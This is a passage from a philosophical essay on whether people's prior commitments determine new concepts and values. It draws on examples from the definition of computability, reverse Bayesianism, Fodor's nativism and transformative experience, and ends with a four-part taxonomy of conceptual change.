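Shapiro thinks nothing in the earlier use of the word favoured either definition. Mathematicians kept the standard one because it was fruitful. For example, a program can list all the functions computable in the standard sense, but no program can list exactly those computable functions that have a value for every input.

The defender can also use this history to argue that the choice of definition was fixed before anyone made it. Which definition is more fruitful is a matter of logic, because it depends on what follows from each. If mathematicians in 1930 were already disposed to prefer the more fruitful one, their preference and the logical facts together determined the choice. The argument works if they had a definite standard of fruitfulness. But a theory can be fruitful by yielding more theorems, simplifying old ones or being useful in other fields, and two definitions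 may each do better in a different way.

Sometimes the old principles conflict. People once accepted both that a whole is larger than any of its parts and that two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. But the whole numbers pair off with the even numbers (1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on), even though the even numbers are only a part of them. Georg Cantor kept the principle about pairing and built the modern theory of infinite sizes on it. According to Shapiro, Paolo Mancosu showed in 2009 that a consistent theory can keep the principle about parts instead, though it is less elegant.

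One could ask whether "computable" or "same size" still means what it used to. Waismann thought such questions have no sharp answer, because the expression "means the same" is too blurred. If he was right, there may be no fact about whether Cantor discovered something about the old concept of size or replaced it.

### Choosing a definition and reasoning from it

Wei Dai argues under *Morality Isn't Logical* that making a concept precise takes a different kind of reasoning from using it afterwards. This applies to polyhedra as well as to irrational numbers. Mathematicians can check a proof about polyhedra once they have a definition, but they could not have proved which definition to adopt.

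A commenter in the same discussion thought that precise versions of moral words could improve on the ordinary ones, much as a definition based on genes would improve on the everyday concept of a dog. Dai was also asked to choose among several possible meanings of "morality", including the decision procedure that would produce the most good experience relative to bad and the one that would best satisfy people's preferences. Suppose that Ann's dying uncle would feel happier if she told him the comforting lie, but would prefer to know the truth. By the first definition Ann should lie, at least if nobody else is affected, and by the second she should tell the truth. She can work out both results, but she can't learn from either calculation which definition to use. Dai answered that by "morality" he meant the part of what one really ought to do that concerns values, which describes what he wants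 to know but doesn't give him a way to calculate it.

The three-part model of philosophy in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* can accommodate this kind of choice. Lakatos's students propose definitions, evaluate them by the theorems they allow, and update the hidden state that guides both activities. For example, after meeting several monstrous counterexamples, they are warier of steps that look obvious. Each part of the model has a rough counterpart in the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues use to construct a logical inductor.

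| Part of Dai's model | Counterpart in the algorithm | What the counterpart leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | A new trader joins the market each day | The list of traders is fixed in advance, and no trader can add a word to the language |
| Evaluating ideas | Traders gain or lose as theorems arrive | There is no way to judge a proposal on which no theorem bears |
| Updating the hidden state | Wealth moves from one trader to another | Wealth affects prices, but not which trader joins next or which sentences count as established |

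Logical induction therefore covers evaluation best, and only where something eventually settles the bets. Dai warns against a similar imbalance in AI systems. It might not be very hard to train a system to evaluate philosophical ideas and then have it search for the ones it rates most highly. But there are few examples to teach it how people propose ideas, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Without a deeper understanding of philosophy, Dai sees no way to be confident that a system would be safe without those two parts.

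### Probabilities for possibilities nobody had considered

Dai also suggests that philosophy helps people deal with new kinds of situations, by letting them notice that something is unfamiliar and feel confused instead of confidently applying old habits. A commenter replied that an ordinary Bayesian reasoner could do the same. If she sees a coin land heads a thousand times, she becomes nearly certain that it always will. When it then lands tails, her confidence spreads over many other possible biases, and the commenter thinks this spreading is confusion.

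But she had considered all those biases from the start, whereas a mathematician who has never thought of a solid with a hole through it has not assigned any probability to one. Economists call not knowing that something is possible *unawareness*. *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism* distinguishes it from a lack of information, which is not knowing which of several possibilities is true.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for what should happen when a person becomes aware of new possibilities. They called it *reverse Bayesianism*. If P gives her old probabilities and P⁺ her new ones, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B that she had already considered,

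> P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B).

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson illustrate the rule with someone wondering which film a cinema will show. Suppose she gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, then realises that it might be a drama. The rule does not determine how much the drama should get, but if she gives it 0.2, she must divide the remaining 0.8 in the old ratio of three to two, so the thriller gets 0.48 and the comedy 0.32. This is an *expansion*, because the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones. In a *refinement*, she instead divides up the old possibilities, for example by realising that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow. The thriller then keeps its 0.6, which she splits between thrillers with easy dialogue and thrillers with hard dialogue.

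In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2018) relax Karni and Vierø's earlier model by allowing a discovery to rule out states that had seemed possible.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is plausible in the limited settings its defenders had in mind, but deny that it holds generally. Suppose the film is in a foreign language and the cinema's owner seems to her rather simple-minded. Once she thinks about the difficulty of the dialogue, she becomes 90% confident that it will be easy. If 80% of films with easy dialogue are thrillers, and 30% of those with hard dialogue are, the thriller's probability should be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 3:2 to 3:1, and she has not been irrational. Expansions can also rationally change such ratios. A man who sees his partner enter his best friend's house, when she had said she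 would be working late, may become convinced that they are having an affair. If someone suggests that they might be planning his surprise party, he should lower the probability of an affair relative to the probability that they are just good friends.

A defender of the rule could say that these people first become aware of something and then revise their opinions in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since nothing happens between the two. They think a new possibility changes how a person understands the old ones, so there is no clear boundary between the opinions it affects and those it doesn't. This seems true of Gettier's readers, who saw old cases of justified true belief differently once they became aware that a well-supported belief could be right by luck.

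### What a person was disposed to think all along

Mahtani (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*. Suppose you are staying with Bob and his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, who is the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. "The landlord", "a tenant" and "Bob" each had a probability of 0.5. If all the old ratios have to stay the same, each must stay at 0.5, which leaves zero probability for another tenant. A more sensible response is to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, for instance by giving each of the three people a probability of one third, which raises the probability that the singer is a tenant to two thirds.

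Now suppose you are about to toss a fair coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so "tails" and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. Then you realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. This time you should keep heads and tails equal and lower the probability of the lion, perhaps to 0.4. If you treated this case like the first one and kept heads and the lion equal, you might give each 0.45 and Stonehenge 0.1. You would then think a fair coin was more likely to land tails because its tails side might show a different picture.

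The old probabilities are the same in the two cases, but the right responses differ. Mahtani concludes that no rule based only on those probabilities can be correct. She thinks that people already have dispositions towards many possibilities they have not consciously considered. For example, you will hardly be surprised to learn of another tenant if Bob's home looks like communal housing, but you will be astonished if you have visited his small flat dozens of times. Your earlier dispositions would explain this difference.

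Mahtani's account helps the computation view because it shows how a person's specification could determine her response to a possibility she has never thought about. But Mahtani allows that the account may not cover radically new concepts or experiences that transform a person. The tenant example doesn't involve a radically new concept, because you already had the concept of a tenant before you thought of a second one.

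Another approach is to reserve some probability from the start for "something else". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this helps, because the person has no idea what "something else" includes. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to the problem if we treat every growth in awareness as a refinement, in which people learn to distinguish possibilities they had previously treated as one. On this view, the picture frame was among the possibilities all along. A mathematician could use this account to include the frame in her reasoning, but she would still need some other way to decide whether to call it a polyhedron.

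### Whether anyone can learn a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that people cannot learn fundamentally new concepts. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, explain his argument with experiments in which people learn a made-up word. Someone sees several objects and works out that a "dax" is anything small or red. To test this hypothesis, she must already have the concepts *small*, *red* and *or*. She has learned which combination of her old concepts the word stands for. If the word had stood for something she could not express by combining old concepts, she could not have formed the hypothesis. Fodor also thought that most concepts expressed by a single word are not combinations of simpler ones. He concluded that these concepts must be innate, including the concept of a carburetor.

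If Fodor was right, people never acquire concepts that go beyond what their minds could already express. The psychologist Susan Carey (2014) rejects two of his premises in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*. The first is that all learning consists of testing hypotheses. An animal that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food will learn to avoid that food without needing to compare any hypotheses. The second is that people can build new concepts only by logically combining old ones.

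Carey's main example against the second premise is how children learn to count. They first memorise "one, two, three, four" as a list with almost no meaning. Over many months they learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Eventually they realise that each word stands for one more than the word before it. Carey calls this process *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and argues that the resulting concept of *seven* is not a logical combination of concepts the child already had.

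The philosopher Georges Rey objected that bootstrapping only makes a concept *manifest*, meaning available for use. In his terms, a child *possesses* any concept that could become manifest, so she possessed *seven* all along. Carey calls this notion of possession "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that people could come to use the concepts they end up using.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, similarly distinguishes a learner's *latent* hypotheses, which are all those it could represent, from its *explicit* hypotheses, which are those it has formed. She compares the learner to an English typewriter with endless paper, which can produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The latent hypotheses are like all the documents it could type, and the explicit ones are like the documents somebody has typed, which are the only ones a person can read, edit or burn. Perfors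 concludes that Fodor's claim is true but trivial if it is about latent concepts, and that explicit concepts need not be innate.

Rule and Piantadosi also think that new concepts probably can't expand what people can express in principle, because a small set of basic operations is enough to express anything a computer can compute. In practice, people don't have the time or memory to reach most combinations of those operations, so building new concepts greatly changes what they can think. DreamCoder gets the same kind of advantage from its library.

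But even if every concept is latent in Ann's mind, this does not help to show that her philosophical answers are too. The typewriter can produce a textbook that counts picture frames as polyhedra and another that excludes them, so being able to express a definition does not commit anyone to it. *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023) adds that a mind that generates hypotheses by random sampling may happen to test one it could not have produced at will. Two people with the same latent concepts could then form different concepts and make different decisions as a result.

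### Values a person does not yet have

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices where a person cannot know what an option would be like until she has taken it, and where taking it would also change what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child. Suppose Ann values her independence and does not want to be a parent, but would love her child more than anything if she had one. Whether she gave up some independence to have a child or stayed childless and kept it, she would be glad of her choice. Paul argues that Ann cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and asking how much she would value it.

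The computation view easily handles the case where Ann's present values, plus full information about parenthood, would lead her to want a child. In that case, she has not worked out the consequences of her own values. On David Lewis's theory, our values are what we would want to want if we could fully imagine the thing in question, which suggests this reading. But fully imagining a parent's love might give Ann some of that love. The calculation would then have changed the values it was supposed to apply, and it is hard to say whether she would have found out what she cares about or started to care about something else.

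In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard considers people who try to acquire a value. A student takes a class in classical music because she wants to appreciate it, though it bores her now. She may promise herself chocolate for staying awake, but this isn't her reason for taking the class. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, which she grasps only partly and expects to understand better once she has changed.

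Callard is responding to a dilemma about self-creation. If the student's later love of music follows from values she already has, it is not a fundamentally new value. If it doesn't, choosing it seems arbitrary. A defender of the computation view will prefer the first option and say that the student already wanted to appreciate whatever is beautiful, and that music is beautiful. Callard thinks both options misdescribe the student. In Callard's view, the later value is the standard by which the student's earlier efforts count as progress or failure, and her earlier values do not justify it.

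This reverses the direction of explanation in the computation view. I find it plausible for music, because people who come to love it can usually point to things they had failed to hear. It is less reassuring in general, since a brainwashed person may also approve of how she has changed. Callard does not treat every change of values as aspiration, but the student cannot tell from her later approval alone whether her own change was aspiration.

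### Including the process that makes new concepts

The defender's last reply is to add to the specification whatever process gives people new concepts and values. An argument from Perfors seems to support this. Any explanation of how a learner comes to have a hypothesis it could not represent before would have to describe some process. Everything that process could produce would form a larger space, in which the new hypothesis was already latent. The only alternative is that hypotheses appear for no reason anyone could explain. If the specification includes the process, then Ann's future definitions, and even her love for a child she may never have, are among the possible outputs of what she already is.

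One difficulty is that these outputs depend on what happens to her. The process might lead her to one concept of kindness if she nurses a dying uncle and to another if she spends those months in a law court. The enlarged specification gives a conclusion for each possible life, as the table for "water" gave one for each kind of lake. Speakers are willing to let the lakes determine what "water" applies to, but Ann would consider her career irrelevant to whether a lie can be kind. She could specify an ideal life that includes every relevant experience, but some experiences exclude others. For example, someone who becomes a parent at twenty can't also find out what it is like to reach fifty without ever having had children.

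The reply also counts too much as reasoning. Fodor distinguished learning a concept from acquiring it through a drug or a bump on the head. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, he thought learning required the learner's evidence to bear some rational relation to what she learned. If the specification includes *whatever* process produces Ann's concepts, a concept she gets from a bump on the head answers her question just as much as one she gets from an argument. The defence then succeeds only in the sense that everything a mind does is computation. To make a stronger claim, a defender has to limit the specification to processes Ann would endorse by her existing standards, and those standards may support one new concept, several, or none.

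### Four kinds of change

We can therefore sort conceptual changes by how they relate to what people already had.

| What changes | Example | Do the earlier commitments fix the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone proves a theorem in the old language | A solid with known corners, edges and faces satisfies Euler's equation | Yes |
| Someone introduces a conservative definition | Boolos's N | Yes, and the definition makes the result easier to reach |
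| Someone adds a claim or rule that the old dispositions uniquely endorse | 2⁰ = 1 | Yes, if the specification includes those dispositions |
| Someone makes an addition on which the old dispositions are silent, or which changes them | Whether a picture frame is a polyhedron; becoming a parent | No |

Exponents give an example of the third kind, which is easy to miss. Suppose that 2ⁿ means n twos multiplied together. This definition makes 2³ equal to 8 but gives no value for 2⁰, since there is nothing to multiply. However, people already rely on the law that 2ᵐ × 2ⁿ = 2ᵐ⁺ⁿ. If they want it to hold for zero as well, then 2⁰ × 2³ must equal 2³, so 2⁰ must be 1. This answer follows from the old definition combined with people's wish to keep the law, though not from the definition alone.

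The same law does not settle the value of 0⁰. It requires that 0⁰ × 0³ = 0³, which is true whatever number 0⁰ is, because 0³ is 0. Applying the law to 0⁰ × 0⁰ narrows the choice to 0 or 1. Every other number to the power 0 is 1, which suggests that 0⁰ should be 1, but 0 to any positive power is 0, which suggests 0. Mathematicians often choose 1 because it makes other formulas simpler, and sometimes leave 0⁰ undefined.

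The computation view explains the first two kinds of change very well. It also explains the third, provided its defenders drop the idea that answers follow from the meanings of words alone. Some philosophical innovations are probably of the third kind. For example, many of Gettier's readers may have been disposed to accept some requirement that excludes luck once they saw why it was needed, even if their concept of knowledge did not strictly imply it. But no particular requirement has won general agreement, so they may not have been disposed towards any single one.

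The view does not explain the fourth kind. It can explain what people work out after such a change, and perhaps why they rejected some of the alternatives. But if their earlier dispositions did not settle the question, nothing in the specification made the option they chose correct. If the change altered their dispositions, people may approve of whichever set they judge by, old or new.

It is hard to tell whether people's dispositions favour a single answer or only seem to. Independent agreement is some evidence that they do. In the 1930s Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and others proposed very different definitions of "computable". Among functions that have a value for every input, all the definitions picked out the same ones. This suggests that mathematicians who were willing to ignore practical limits already had something definite in mind. But people may also agree because nobody has thought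 of a good alternative. Cantor's way of comparing infinite collections could easily have seemed the only reasonable one before there was a consistent theory that kept the principle that the whole is greater than the part.

A single episode can also include several kinds of change. By deciding to count picture frames as polyhedra, mathematicians settled something that the old use of the word had left open. Their later proof that the total for such a solid is 2 − 2h worked out a consequence, and no further decision about the word could have changed the frame's total.
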